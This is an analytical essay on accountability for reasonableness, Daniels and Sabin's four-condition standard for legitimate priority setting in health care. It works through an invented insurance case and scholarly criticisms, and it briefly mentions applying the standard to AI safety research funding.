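# Accountability for reasonableness as a legitimacy standard for setting research priorities, in health and in AI safety

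## What problem is accountability for reasonableness meant to solve?

Accountability for reasonableness (A4R) is an account of what makes a decision about scarce resources legitimate when the people it affects disagree about which principles should guide it. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed it in the 1990s with American health insurers in mind, and health systems in several other countries later took it up. It consists of four conditions on how an organization makes its decisions, which do not specify which patients to treat.

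A4R governs priority setting, which means deciding, or advising on, which of several worthwhile uses of a scarce resource comes first. Evidence that a drug does not work is enough to reject it, without any theory of justice. Priority setting starts when every option would do somebody some good but there is not enough money to fund them all, so a person with a reasonable claim goes without.

### Why agreed principles run out

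Suppose a regional health authority has a million dollars left and two proposals for spending it, and it cannot split the money between them. One would treat 10 people with a fatal illness and give each of them 20 more years in good health. The other would relieve a chronic complaint in 1,000 people, a benefit worth about as much to each of them as three more months in good health.

Health economists make such comparisons in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is one year of life in full health. Treating the 10 yields 10 × 20 = 200 QALYs, and treating the 1,000 yields 1,000 × 0.25 = 250. Cost-effectiveness analysis, which ranks treatments by the health they produce per dollar, therefore ranks treating the thousand higher. Many people will feel that this is wrong, because ten early deaths matter more to them than any number of mild complaints. Others will answer that the thousand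 are people too, and that refusing to add up their benefits amounts to ignoring them. More precise measurement would not settle the disagreement. If the relief were worth nine weeks of full health instead of thirteen, the thousand's total would fall to about 173 QALYs and treating the ten would rank higher, but hardly anyone would change their moral view because of that difference.

In *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status* (1998), Daniels identifies three separate questions in disputes like this one and calls them "unsolved rationing problems".

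The invented case is mostly about aggregation, the question of when modest benefits to many people may outweigh large benefits to a few. Oregon faced this question in June 1990, when its Health Services Commission released a list of treatments ranked by costs and benefits. The list placed tooth capping above appendectomy. An appendectomy cost about $4,000, which would pay for many caps, and their combined benefit exceeded that of one life-saving operation. Some critics blamed crude data. Daniels thinks the problem is more basic, because people's intuitions come from comparing one patient with another and give little guidance on comparing one with many. He credits the philosopher Frances Kamm with some progress. In her view, trivial benefits should not count against a life at all, while serious ones, such as saving people's arms, might add up to enough to outweigh it. But he does not think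 her principles can decide many real cases.

Daniels describes two extreme positions on how much priority the worst-off patients should get. A "maximin" rule always gives priority to whoever starts out sickest, however little the treatment achieves. A "maximize" rule gives priority to the treatment with the greatest total benefit, regardless of who receives it. When two treatments have nearly equal benefits, most people prefer the one for the sicker group. They switch once that choice sacrifices a large amount of total benefit, but they differ a good deal over how large the sacrifice must be.

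The remaining problem is how to weigh best outcomes against fair chances. Alice and Betty are the same age, have waited equally long for a heart transplant, and will each die within a week without one. Only one heart is available. Alice would live 2 years with it and Betty 20. Giving it to Betty produces the best outcome, but Alice can reasonably ask why she should give up her only chance of survival because somebody else would gain more, and she may demand a lottery. The philosopher Dan Brock proposed a weighted lottery, in which Alice gets perhaps a one-in-ten chance. Daniels likes that this gives some weight to both considerations, but he thinks people would have to agree on the weights by deliberating, and he doubts that our intuitions already contain them.

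Daniels's evidence that these disagreements will last is fairly informal. Much of it comes from putting hypothetical cases to groups of students and health professionals. Small minorities took each extreme position, and most people were spread out in between. He adds that Nord, who surveyed Norwegians on such trade-offs, found systematic differences between subgroups, and that a Swedish government commission gave the sickest patients more weight than many of Daniels's own students would. This evidence doesn't measure the disagreement precisely, but the argument doesn't need much precision, because Daniels claims only that nobody now has a solution the public would accept and that none is likely soon.

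Daniels's own theory of justice extends that of John Rawls. Its central idea is fair equality of opportunity, which gives health special moral importance because illness narrows the range of lives open to a person. In *Justice and procedure*, Rid tests how far this principle goes with a case adapted from Daniels. A health provider must decide whether to pay for an expensive chemotherapy for advanced cancer, which adds two months of life in roughly 60% of patients who have no other options, or keep the money for treatments that achieve more. Fair equality of opportunity excludes some answers, such as covering the drug for one race only, but Daniels accepts that it permits either of these two. So "running out" here means that the principles people might agree on are too general to choose between the options in dispute, even though a decision-maker with a budget to set this year has to choose.

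### Legitimacy and fairness

A patient who loses out can complain that the decision makers had no right to decide, or that they decided in a way the patient cannot accept. The first complaint is about legitimacy, the moral authority of a person or body to make a decision that binds or affects others. The second is about fairness, the moral acceptability of the decision or the process to those affected. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management initiative*, a case study of priority setting in health care, makes a similar distinction and adds that a commitment to fair decision making can strengthen a body's legitimacy.

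Authority and fair process can still exist without each other. An elected health minister with undoubted authority over the drug budget may use it unfairly, in a closed meeting with one manufacturer. A patients' charity might hold a scrupulous public deliberation, hear everybody and publish every argument, but it would have no standing to tell a hospital what to buy.

Legitimacy is useful here because a citizen can think a coverage decision is mistaken and still think the government or insurer was entitled to make it. Smith (2017), in *The Many Uses of Legitimacy in Medical Ethics*, describes a rough consensus among scholars that a legitimate government or insurer has the authority to allocate resources even though reasonable people disagree about which allocation is just.

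Experts do not have this authority on every question. Smith gives an example from psychiatry. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual used to attribute many depressive symptoms in the first two months after a death to grief, and so excluded them from the diagnosis of major depression. The 2013 edition dropped that exclusion, and critics feared that doctors would medicate ordinary mourning. Smith reports that Sabin and Daniels argued that the association had authority over the scientific questions but not over ethics and public policy. Expertise in depression does not entitle a committee to decide for everyone else how to weigh a missed illness against needless treatment.

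Daniels often writes "legitimate and fair" together, which can blur the distinction between legitimacy and fairness. Daniels (2000) connects the two in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, by arguing that the moral legitimacy of limits depends on both who has the authority to set them and how they set them. A4R mainly addresses how limits are set, and offers much less help in determining who should set them.

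### Private insurers and the demand for reasons

Who should decide was an awkward question in the United States in the 1990s. President Clinton's plan for universal coverage collapsed in 1994, and the job of containing costs fell largely to managed care organizations, private insurers that also control which treatments their members receive. In 2000, Sabin described how the country had adopted managed care as a private-sector answer to the public problem of allocating limited care fairly, "while pretending that the problem does not exist". Nobody had elected these companies, and patients and doctors widely suspected them of putting their own finances first. According to Daniels's editorial, similar distrust was growing in publicly run systems.

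Daniels and Sabin took up what they called "the legitimacy problem for insurers" in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. The problem is why a patient should accept a private insurer's refusal as anything more than an exercise of power.

One possible reply is market accountability. Insurers disclose what their plans cover, how much they cost and how well they perform. Consumers use this information to compare plans and choose one, and a company that sets foolish limits loses members. On this view, the insurer owes its customers good information about the product but not a justification for each limit, because they accepted the limits when they enrolled.

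The reply requires a lot of the consumer. Many Americans get their insurance through an employer that offers only one or two plans. A healthy person choosing a plan can't know which refusal will matter in five years, since the treatment may not exist yet, and a sick person will find it hard to shop around. Daniels notes in the 1998 paper that people often have no real choice to seek alternatives. Even a member who does leave still hasn't learned why the insurer refused.

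That last point matters because the reasons were often obscure. Daniels says that managed care organizations usually judged a new treatment by comparing it with the existing treatment for the same patients, never with what the money could do for different patients. He mentions clopidogrel, a blood thinner that was then far more expensive than aspirin and about 8% better at preventing heart attacks in people at high risk. An insurer that declines to cover such a drug leaves the patient at greater risk on the assumption that the money has a better use elsewhere. But it seldom identifies that use, which might be another patient's surgery or might not be medical at all.

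Accountability for reasons would require the insurer to state its grounds publicly and to rely on grounds that the patient can recognize as relevant to sharing limited care, even if the patient would have weighed them differently. Daniels makes a parallel argument about voting. If a group can buy only one flavour of ice cream, counting preferences is a good way to choose it. But moral convictions are different from tastes, and people who lose a vote on a moral question have a fair complaint if the only reason they are given is that the majority preferred something else. When both sides have had to argue from considerations that the other accepts as relevant, the losers at least know that the decision did not rest on mere preference. The same objection applies to markets, because they also reflect people's choices without the reasons for them.

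By 2000 Daniels was making the case for A4R in publicly funded systems too. Some countries with universal coverage had appointed national commissions to write down principles for setting priorities, and he cites Holm's judgment that the results were too general and unclear to use. In his BMJ editorial, Daniels concludes that it is easier to establish a fair process than to agree on principles. People who disagree about how much the sickest should count may still agree that nobody should ration in secret. A body that has to explain each decision also builds up a record against which others can check later ones. Daniels places A4R between two older positions, explicit rationing, whose defenders wanted principles stated in advance, and implicit rationing, whose defenders did not. A4R does without such principles but requires openness about the reasoning.

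The editorial gives only modest support for the "easier" part. It accompanied a study by Singer and colleagues of committees deciding on new cardiac and cancer technologies, and the participants valued transparency and the chance to revise decisions. But Daniels points out that these committees never had to compare very different benefits for different groups of patients under a fixed budget. The study therefore could not show that a fair process can handle that hard case.

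The four conditions of A4R are these:

- Publicity: decisions and the reasons for them must be publicly accessible.
- Relevance: the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people, meaning people who seek terms of cooperation that they can justify to one another, can accept as relevant to the decision.
- Revision and appeals: there must be a way to challenge a decision and to change it in light of new evidence or argument.
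- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

Daniels and Sabin (2008), in an update also titled *Accountability for reasonableness*, add that the right form for such a process depends on the institution. They also say that, whatever its form, its decisions must meet general requirements of justice, such as the ban on discrimination.

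### From treatments to research

Daniels remarks in the 1998 paper that his rationing problems would also arise outside medicine, in legal aid, special education or income support. They arise in research too. Money and skilled researchers are limited, so a funder that backs one good project leaves another undone, and the people who would have benefited from it may never learn that anyone considered it. Surveys and expert panels that rank research topics also set priorities, even though they spend no money on the research, because their rankings are advice about which topics should come first. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that do not do what their developers intend. A funder with money for only one project in this field might have to choose between a method for detecting deception in future models and a study of injuries that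 current systems cause. The two projects would protect different people at different times.

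## What does each of the four conditions require?

Daniels and Sabin's shortest definition of A4R contains two demands. The decision-maker should publish the reasons for important limits, and "fair-minded" people must be able to agree that those reasons are relevant to caring for patients with limited resources. *Who decides who goes first?* (2025), an article on who should choose the criteria for allocating care, quotes this definition. The other two conditions, appeals and enforcement, support both demands. Appeals let people act on the published reasons, and enforcement stops a decision-maker from dropping the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

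An invented case shows how the conditions fit together. An insurer with 500,000 members has to decide whether to pay for a new infusion that slows a rare inherited muscle disease. The infusion works, but only modestly, and it is very expensive. The insurer's coverage committee declines it, posts this notice on its website and mails it to every member with the disease:

> From 1 March we will not pay for the new infusion. In the only completed trial, adults who received it kept the ability to walk about seven months longer than adults who did not. Nobody yet knows whether it lengthens life. It costs $240,000 per patient per year, so treating the 50 members who qualify would cost about $12 million a year. The same money will pay for supervised exercise programmes for 4,000 members with heart disease, which we expect to prevent about 40 heart attacks a year. We gave extra weight to members with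 the muscle disease, because it is severe and they have no other treatment, but we judged the benefit too small and too uncertain to come first. Members who think these reasons do not fit their own case can appeal within 60 days. We will review the policy when the trial's two-year results appear, or sooner if the price falls.

Elena, a 34-year-old member, has the disease and can appeal to a panel whose members had no part in the original decision. Each year the state insurance regulator inspects a sample of the insurer's refusals and can order the insurer to reopen any decision if the insurer withheld its reasons, relied on improper ones or failed to hear appeals properly. On these facts, the insurer meets all four conditions even though Elena still does not get the infusion.

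### Publicity

*Health care priority setting* gives the usual wording of the publicity condition in an overview of the field: "limit-setting decisions and their rationales must be publicly accessible". A limit-setting decision is one that restricts the care people can get. For insurers, the condition mainly adds a requirement to make their reasons public, because almost every insurer already tells its members what it will not pay for.

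Daniels defends the publicity condition in his BMJ editorial by saying that "there must be no secrets where justice is involved". People should not have to accept a decision that affects their well-being without knowing the grounds for it. He applies this to everyone affected, and notes that the study by Singer and colleagues did not state whether the cardiac and cancer committees had explained their reasons to all of those people.

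A decision-maker who announces decisions without giving the reasons does not meet the publicity condition. Kapiriri and Martin (2006), in *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, interviewed 70 planners, doctors and nurses at a large Ugandan hospital. Its managers announced budget decisions in circulars and at meetings but did not explain them. One respondent thought this hurt the managers, because people blamed them for shortages but tended to change their minds when they learned how little money there was.

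Elena's insurer could fall short in a similar way by writing to her that the infusion is "not medically necessary". She could not tell from that phrase whether the committee doubted the trial, objected to the price or questioned her diagnosis. The insurer could also publish the notice with the price blacked out because it had promised the manufacturer confidentiality, so outsiders could not check the comparison with the exercise programmes.

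It is unclear how much decision-makers must do to make their reasons "accessible". A page deep in an insurer's website is accessible to someone who already suspects that the insurer limits care and knows where to look. Rid argues that many people don't know or won't go looking, so decision-makers should actively communicate their reasons, for instance through newsletters or public events, rather than just post them.

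Published reasons also accumulate, much as case law does. Common-law judges explain their rulings, and lawyers cite those explanations in later cases. A judge who wants to depart from an earlier ruling has to show how the new case differs or why the earlier reasoning was wrong. Suppose that two years ago Elena's insurer agreed to pay for a kidney drug with a similar price and a similarly modest benefit, and explained that the patients had no other treatment. Her patients' association can now compare the two notices. The insurer will have to point to a relevant difference or admit that one of the decisions was wrong, and from either answer the next patient will learn more about how much the lack of an alternative counts. This is how A4R can do without principles written in advance. In Daniels's words, a fair process lets people "develop those reasons over time as we face real cases".

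The analogy with courts is limited, because the four conditions do not require an insurer to follow its own earlier decisions. Rid imagines a provider that pays for an expensive chemotherapy in the first half of the year because it favours giving patients a last chance, then refuses it in the second half because it favours the best overall outcomes. Each decision could rest on good reasons. Rid doubts that publicity and appeals would reliably prevent such inconsistency and proposes a separate requirement of consistency, which would apply only within one organization. Daniels accepts that two insurers can weigh the same considerations differently, as long as each decides fairly, so Elena has no complaint merely because a rival company covers the infusion.

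If the insurer kept its reasons secret and the other conditions somehow still held, Elena could appeal, but she would have to guess which argument to answer. Even if the committee had reasoned well, she would have no way of knowing it, and the patients' association could never have found the conflict with the kidney decision.

### Relevance

The relevance condition restricts which reasons count, since an insurer could meet the publicity condition by publishing a terrible one. *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say* (2005) reproduces a version in which a rationale must rest on "evidence, reasons, and principles that fair-minded parties can agree are relevant" to meeting the diverse needs of a covered population with limited resources. Elena's insurer owes an explanation to the members with heart disease as well as to her, so what else $12 million could buy is relevant,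 even though it has nothing to do with her own illness.

Fair-minded people look for terms they can justify to one another. They need no expertise and can have a personal stake. Elena is fair-minded if she argues for the infusion on grounds she would also accept from a heart patient arguing against it.

Rid finds two examples of excluded reasons in Daniels's work: religious reasons and mere disadvantage. A committee might sincerely believe that inherited disease is a divine trial that medicine should not interrupt, but people of another faith, or of none, could not be expected to accept that as a ground for refusing care. Elena loses out under the policy, but every possible policy disadvantages somebody, so her loss alone cannot count against this one. She needs a further reason, such as that her illness is unusually severe or that the committee undercounted the benefit.

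Asking the people involved which reasons are relevant will not always identify the bad ones. At the Ugandan hospital, managers allocated money partly by a formula based on beds, emergencies and patient numbers. Staff in paediatrics, which received almost 40% of emergencies, believed that departments whose leaders lobbied got more than the formula implied. Kapiriri and Martin report that respondents who had gained from lobbying thought it should count as a relevant reason. A fair-minded person would presumably reject it, because a department head's persistence is not evidence of how sick the patients are.

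Two people can accept the same reasons as relevant and still reach opposite conclusions because they weigh them differently. *Equity and fair process in scaling up antiretroviral treatment* (2006), a World Health Organization case study of HIV treatment in Tanzania, describes such a dispute. Some stakeholders put sustainability first and wanted slow growth, so that the programme would not overburden weak clinics and everyone who started the drugs could stay on them for life. Others put urgency first and wanted to treat as many people as possible as soon as possible. A fair-minded person on either side could understand the other side's concern. Yet one national plan from 2003 aimed to have up to 15,000 people on treatment by the end of 2006, while another from the same year aimed for 151,000.

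Elena is in the same position. She lost, but she can agree that the insurer ought to care about preventing 40 heart attacks and that the evidence for the infusion is thin, while still thinking that a severe disease with no other treatment should have outweighed both. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on ethics in digital health, compares this attitude to accepting a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate after a fair trial while disagreeing with it.

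Elena may not actually feel this way. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a protocol for evaluating health commissioners in England, notes that Daniels and Sabin regard their claims as normative. Elena has good reason to accept the insurer's authority to decide, and if she remains furious, that does not show that the process was unfair. Contentment does not show that a process was fair either, since members who trust their insurer may be content with one that gives them no reasons.

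When argument from relevant reasons doesn't resolve a disagreement about weights, the committee may vote. Daniels suggests requiring a majority or perhaps a super-majority. Rid objects that this is too vague, because the result can depend on the voting rule and the number of options.

Rid's more basic complaint is that one of Daniels's definitions is circular. It defines relevant reasons as those that fair-minded people can accept, and fair-minded people as those who look for reasons relevant to meeting health needs fairly. The version based on mutual justification avoids the circle, but Rid thinks it adds little, since people who want to justify themselves to one another are the same people whose disagreement created the problem. This criticism seems right if the condition is meant to choose between good reasons, but the condition can still filter out bad ones. For example, it rules out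 a refusal based on the chairman's dislike of the manufacturer, though it can't settle whether the insurer should favour Elena or the heart patients.

A body can also use sensible reasons without fully meeting the relevance condition. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management initiative* rated expert panels in Ontario as having met it only partially. Most of the panels relied on similar and defensible factors, but nobody had spelled these factors out or tried to apply them consistently across decisions. No members of the public took part, so there was no way to know whether the public would have picked the same factors.

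Suppose Elena's insurer is completely open but drops this condition. In its notice, the insurer explains that the 50 patients are too few to attract bad publicity and too ill to switch to another company. It hears appeals promptly, and the appeal panel applies the same rule. The regulator confirms that the insurer published its true reasons on time. Everyone can now see that the insurer refused Elena out of contempt.

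### Revision and appeals

The WHO case study distinguishes two kinds of challenge that this condition covers. Individuals can appeal when they have legitimate reasons for being exceptions to a policy. Revision changes the policy for everyone.

Elena might point out in her appeal that the trial enrolled only adults who had been ill for at least ten years, whereas she was diagnosed last year. Her neurologist has data suggesting that the infusion protects muscle better at an early stage. She can therefore argue that the committee's main reason, the small benefit, does not apply to her, without claiming that the policy is wrong. If the panel agrees, the insurer pays for her treatment and the policy stands for the other 49.

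Revision might begin when the two-year results show that treated patients kept the ability to walk much longer than the first results suggested. It could also begin with an argument alone, for example if the patients' association points out that the committee considered walking and survival but forgot about breathing, which the disease also affects. In either case the committee has to reopen the whole decision.

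The two kinds of challenge can overlap. If the panel accepts Elena's argument, every other recently diagnosed member has the same claim. If there are 20 of them, the exceptions would cost $4.8 million a year, and the insurer would have changed its policy without admitting it or deciding what to cut. An appeal panel therefore needs to publish its reasons as well, and to notice when an exception has become a rule.

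The condition exists because committees make mistakes and often have to decide about a new treatment when the evidence is poorest. Daniels saw some evidence that revision helps. The cardiac and cancer committees he discussed in his editorial became more sensitive to differences between patients as they revised their decisions. He still thought it was not enough for committees to correct themselves, because the people affected also needed a way to make them correct their mistakes.

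Institutions often rely on informal access to managers instead of a formal appeals process. Doctors at the Ugandan hospital who disagreed with a decision wrote to the director or his deputy, or went to see them. One doctor said it would be nice to have a formal mechanism, or at least to know about it if one existed. Managers seldom revised decisions except in a crisis, and then usually by taking money from another programme. Some staff stopped coming to meetings where they could complain, because nothing happened when they complained. Informal access favours people who are confident or well connected, and it leaves no public record for the next person with the same complaint to use.

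An insurer can meet one half of this condition without the other. If it hears individual appeals but never reconsiders its policies, it can quietly pay for the five members who hire lawyers and go on refusing the other 45, whose cases are just as good. If it reviews its policies every two years but hears no appeals, it may eventually correct its mistake, but by then Elena may no longer be able to walk. If it did neither, it would have no process for correcting what it believed on 1 March, and members could read its reasons but not use them to change its decisions.

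### Enforcement

Either voluntary or public regulation can hold decision-makers to the other three conditions. Rid points out that, in both cases, decision-makers must not be able to change or abandon the requirements merely because it suits them.

Under voluntary regulation, the decision-maker chooses to take on the duties. Elena's insurer might join an accreditation scheme, open its files to the scheme's inspectors and agree to lose its accreditation if it hides its reasons. Under public regulation, a legislature, court or government agency imposes the duties and can enforce them. Voluntary schemes can start without new legislation and can include organisations that no law covers. But an insurer can usually leave a voluntary scheme, and will be most tempted to when it has something embarrassing to explain, so the scheme's value depends on how much the insurer would lose by leaving.

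Some restatements leave out the voluntary option. In *Aligning values and outcomes in priority–setting for health*, which discusses how governments should allocate money for health, the condition requires public regulation. That makes sense for a government, but it is stricter than Daniels and Sabin's version, and a private insurer with an excellent voluntary scheme would fail it.

The enforcer's job is to check the process. Elena's regulator asks whether the insurer published the reasons its committee really used, whether those reasons were of a permissible kind, and whether an independent panel heard the appeals. It does not judge whether the infusion is worth $240,000. A regulator that decided which drugs to cover would become the decision-maker and would need to meet the four conditions too.

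Regulation, even when voluntary, requires that people outside the organization can detect a breach and respond to it. A promise on a website doesn't meet this requirement on its own, and neither does an internal ethics officer who reports to the finance director. *Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage* recommends institutionalizing the process, which would make it part of the organization's standing arrangements so that it does not depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge.

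This condition is easy to neglect because its absence may not show for years. WHO's researchers did not examine it separately for each of Tanzania's decisions, since they were applying the framework in retrospect and the country had built nothing to enforce it. Elena's insurer might behave just as well without a regulator at first. Then, in a bad year, it postpones publishing the reasons for its three most expensive refusals and leaves two seats on the appeal panel empty to save money. It has an excuse for each step. Elena's appeal has to wait until the panel is large enough to hear it, and she can complain only to the insurer.

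### How the wording changed

Daniels and Sabin have restated the conditions several times since their 1997 article on insurers. According to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* (2024), that article already contained all four: relevance, publicity, appeals and enforcement. They later renamed the last two "revision and appeals" and "regulative".

The appeals condition has changed in substance as well as in name. In the earlier wording, which *Priority setting for new technologies in medicine* (2002) reproduces, the chance to revise a decision is part of the mechanism for resolving disputes. The later wording, quoted in *Aligning values and outcomes*, adds opportunities to revise and improve policies more broadly. A committee that follows the later wording should reconsider the infusion when the two-year results appear, even if Elena and the other patients never complain.

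The publicity condition also widened. Daniels and Sabin's *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002, second edition 2008) has a chapter on indirect limits, which restrict care without refusing it. Elena's insurer could agree to cover the infusion but pay neurologists a bonus for keeping prescribing costs low. Nobody would receive a notice of refusal, but fewer patients would get the drug. In Daniels's *Just Health* (2008), the publicity condition explicitly covers both direct and indirect limits, so the insurer would have to disclose the bonus and explain it.

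The relevance condition is harder to trace, because health researchers have often paraphrased it. The 2002 study has "information and principled arguments" where the 2005 study of Ontario hospitals has "evidence, reasons, and principles", and it isn't clear that anyone intended a difference. Changes in whose agreement counts matter more. *Health care priority setting* lists the fair-minded parties as managers, clinicians, patients and consumers in general, so "fair-minded" identifies a set of groups rather than an attitude. In their 2008 update, Daniels and Sabin themselves write that decisions must rest on reasons that "stakeholders" can agree are relevant.

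A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the outcome, whether fair-minded or not. The infusion's manufacturer has $12 million a year at stake, so its refusal to accept cost as a relevant reason would not show that cost is irrelevant. But an insurer can put its reasons to real stakeholders and listen to their answers, whereas a committee that only imagines what fair-minded people would accept may end up relying on its own views. The condition is probably best read as treating stakeholders' objections as evidence about whether a reason is relevant, without giving any single group a veto.

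Sources disagree on whether stakeholders must take part in the decision. WHO credits its list of conditions to the 1997 article, but its publicity condition includes consultations and public hearings, which the standard wording does not mention. Rid reports that Daniels, in *Just Health*, values public involvement only instrumentally, because it can enrich the deliberation and spread knowledge of the decisions. Daniels doubts that the few members of the public who join a committee represent anybody, because no democratic procedure selected them. Rid replies that imperfect ways of representing the public are better than none, just as societies keep criminal courts that sometimes convict the innocent. Rid would add a condition requiring public involvement.

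Others have gone in the same direction, including scholars who proposed a fifth condition on differences of power among participants. The report *Open and Inclusive* recommends that governments let the public participate directly and influence the outcome. *What justifies public engagement in health financing decisions?* (2025) describes this recommendation as new, and the report's criteria on information and oversight as close to what A4R already required.

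On Daniels's view, then, a committee of doctors and accountants could decline Elena's infusion and meet all four conditions without any patients present. He would still have practical reasons to want patients there. A patient might have reminded the committee about breathing before it wrote the notice. The number of lay members also seems to matter, since Daniels drew a lesson from the cardiac committee's only lay member being less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

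## Can a fair procedure do without agreed principles?

Elena's insurer met all four conditions but still refused to pay for her infusion. On Daniels's account, she has good reason to accept the refusal as fair and legitimate, even though nobody has shown her that preventing 40 heart attacks a year matters more than slowing her disease. Several philosophers doubt that the conditions can give her such a reason.

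### From a fair process to a fair outcome

Rid compares A4R with Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice. Pure procedural justice has no standard for the right outcome apart from the procedure. If nobody has tampered with a roulette wheel, the winnings and losses it produces are just. Perfect procedural justice has such a standard, and a procedure that always meets it. If the person who cuts a cake has to take the smallest piece, she will cut equal pieces. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice, because everyone agrees that it should convict only the guilty, but it sometimes convicts the innocent.

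Rid then argues by elimination. Daniels describes A4R as pure procedural justice, but then any decision the insurer reached in the right way would be fair, even one to cover the infusion only for men. Daniels would reject that decision, because he still judges outcomes by fair equality of opportunity. Perfect and imperfect procedural justice don't fit either, because both need a standard that picks out one correct answer. Fair equality of opportunity is too general to choose between Elena and the heart patients, and the relevance condition is no more precise.

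Her own proposal is "constrained pure procedural justice", in which principles of justice first exclude some options and a fair procedure then chooses among the rest. Daniels replied in a brief 2009 note that the later chapters of *Just Health* should already have made this view clear. He seems to accept her interpretation while denying that he had been confusing.

The objection therefore weakens Daniels's presentation more than it weakens A4R. But with the repair, Elena has reason to call the result fair only if the principle that excluded the other options is sound, and Rid leaves open whether fair equality of opportunity is the right principle. Someone who thinks justice requires the greatest total health will say the committee was never free to choose the infusion, while someone who always puts the sickest first will say it had to. Both could approve of every procedural step and still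 deny that the two options were equally just.

Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) argue in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* that Daniels's position has an awkward consequence. If citizens should take part only where justice leaves the answer open, officials should invite them only when they know that citizens cannot make the decision more just. Yet many people want citizens involved because citizens might notice an injustice that experts have missed. The conclusion seems to depend on officials knowing in advance which options justice permits, and they often don't. A patient who reminded Elena's committee about breathing might have changed its view of which decisions were acceptable.

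In *Fair process and the redundancy of bioethics*, Ashcroft (2008) complains more generally that public health bodies have come to treat direct ethical justification as impossibly difficult, and justify their decisions only by how they reached them. He thinks bioethicists who go along with this neglect their duty to produce and defend the best substantive arguments they can. His examples are the ethical frameworks for pandemic influenza planning and for "3 by 5", a United Nations programme to expand HIV treatment. The complaint is fair against a committee that answers every moral challenge by pointing to its procedure, but weaker against A4R, which requires substantive reasons. Rid also notes that Daniels never rules out that philosophers will find more precise principles.

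### Why should the loser accept the decision?

Under A4R, even people who lose are supposed to have reason to abide by the decision. But the insurer can choose the options, gather the evidence and deliberate on its own, and Elena can only appeal afterwards. The relevance condition also excludes some reasons before anyone has discussed them. If a member's faith commands her to care for the sickest first, the committee would already have disqualified the reason she thinks most important. If people have reason to accept a decision only when the decision-maker has properly considered their case, it isn't clear that either woman has reason to accept the outcome.

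One remedy is to involve the public at every stage. Another is to stop excluding reasons by type and judge each one by its consistency, plausibility and explanatory power. The religious member would then get an answer to her reason, which she may find more respectful than having it excluded. But Elena would lose some protection, because a committee that sincerely saw inherited disease as a divine trial would probably find this a plausible reason to refuse her.

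Many theorists regard citizens' consent as necessary for legitimate political decisions. *Legitimate allocation of public healthcare* (Lauridsen and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2009) calls accountability for reasonableness (A4R) an ingenious way around the lack of an agreed principle. But it rejects the argument that A4R and deliberative democracy are together necessary and sufficient for a workable procedure for setting legitimate limits.

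In his 2009 reply, Daniels says he does not expect a fair process to produce consensus on relevant reasons, so people may have to vote. The size of the majority required may depend on the level of the institution. But he also says that deliberation focuses people on reasons that even the losers will agree are relevant. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if people still disagree about which reasons are relevant, some will lose to a reason they consider irrelevant. Daniels may mean only that people will disagree about the weight of reasons they all accept as relevant, but that assumes the agreement on relevance that his critics doubt.

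How much this matters depends on what legitimacy requires. Voorhoeve, Dale and Gopinathan's *Response to Critics of Open and Inclusive* describes three accounts. On the first, power is legitimate if officials use it in ways that all reasonable citizens can accept. A4R does fairly well on this account, because Elena can recognize the insurer's reasons as relevant. On the second, everyone concerned must have had an equal opportunity to take part. Elena had no opportunity to take part, and a better notice would not give her one.

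The third account starts from the worry that officials' superior power puts other people in an inferior position. A4R reduces this problem by requiring officials to use impersonal reasons and to explain their decisions to the people subject to them. Equal influence over the decision would reduce it further, but A4R does not require that. So a defender of the first account can still claim that the four conditions are enough for legitimacy, while defenders of the other two have good grounds to ask for more.

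### How much does the relevance condition exclude?

Critics object that the relevance condition excludes too little and that it implicitly introduces disputed principles. Both objections can be right because the condition can be interpreted in more than one way.

On a loose interpretation, a reason is relevant if it bears on meeting health needs fairly, and each person can define "fairly" by their own theory. Rid also considers a reading on which relevant reasons must not depend on any particular religion or philosophy of life. Giving desperate patients a last chance and getting more health for the money both pass that test, so the condition permits either decision. A strict interpretation admits only reasons consistent with fair equality of opportunity. This excludes more reasons, but it builds a principle that utilitarians may not accept into a procedure that was presented as not needing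 agreement on principles.

Solidarity is a hard case for either interpretation. Roughly, it is the idea that members of a community should support one another in misfortune. Elena's supporters might appeal to it to argue that healthy members should pay for her infusion. A member who bought insurance only to protect herself could reply that she never agreed to that ideal. Either admitting or excluding solidarity as a reason would therefore favour one side.

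Hasman and Holm (2005), in *Accountability for Reasonableness: Opening the Black Box of Process*, use the example of solidarity to question whether the core set of reasons that A4R says everyone will agree on is easy to identify. They add that decision-makers who want to be consistent over time must spell out which reasons qualify and how to balance them. Lauridsen and Lippert-Rasmussen also conclude that A4R's relevance condition does not enable health institutions to separate relevant from irrelevant reasons in general. The condition does exclude some reasons, such as spite, but few people would need a theory to reject those.

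Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, worries more about the considerations the condition admits, starting with cost-effectiveness. Under the condition in *Just Health*, an organization should explain how it provides "value for money", a phrase closely associated with cost-effectiveness. Badano also points out that Daniels's three rationing problems all set total benefit against some concern about who receives it, never two such concerns against each other. He infers that cost-effectiveness has a special place in the theory.

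Badano's objection to adding up benefits across people comes from Rawls. A person may accept a painful operation now for better health later, because she bears both the loss and the gain. Cost-effectiveness analysis treats a whole population as if it were one such person, so Elena would have to give up months of walking to raise a group's total benefit. Defenders of adding up benefits answer that they do treat people as separate, since they count everyone's benefit equally. Badano replies that a person can also weigh her own interests equally, even though they all belong to her, so equal counting isn't enough to treat people as separate. This will persuade readers who already distrust adding up benefits across people. But the heart patients could reasonably answer that 40 heart attacks are worse than one, and Daniels introduced A4R because people disagree about this.

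Badano's second argument concerns weighing, and it is harder to answer. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which drugs Britain's National Health Service must cover, endorses A4R. When a treatment looks too expensive for the health it produces, NICE may also consider factors such as:

- how severe the disease is
- whether the patients are near the end of life, are children or belong to a disadvantaged group
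- whether the technology is innovative
- how strongly stakeholders favour it

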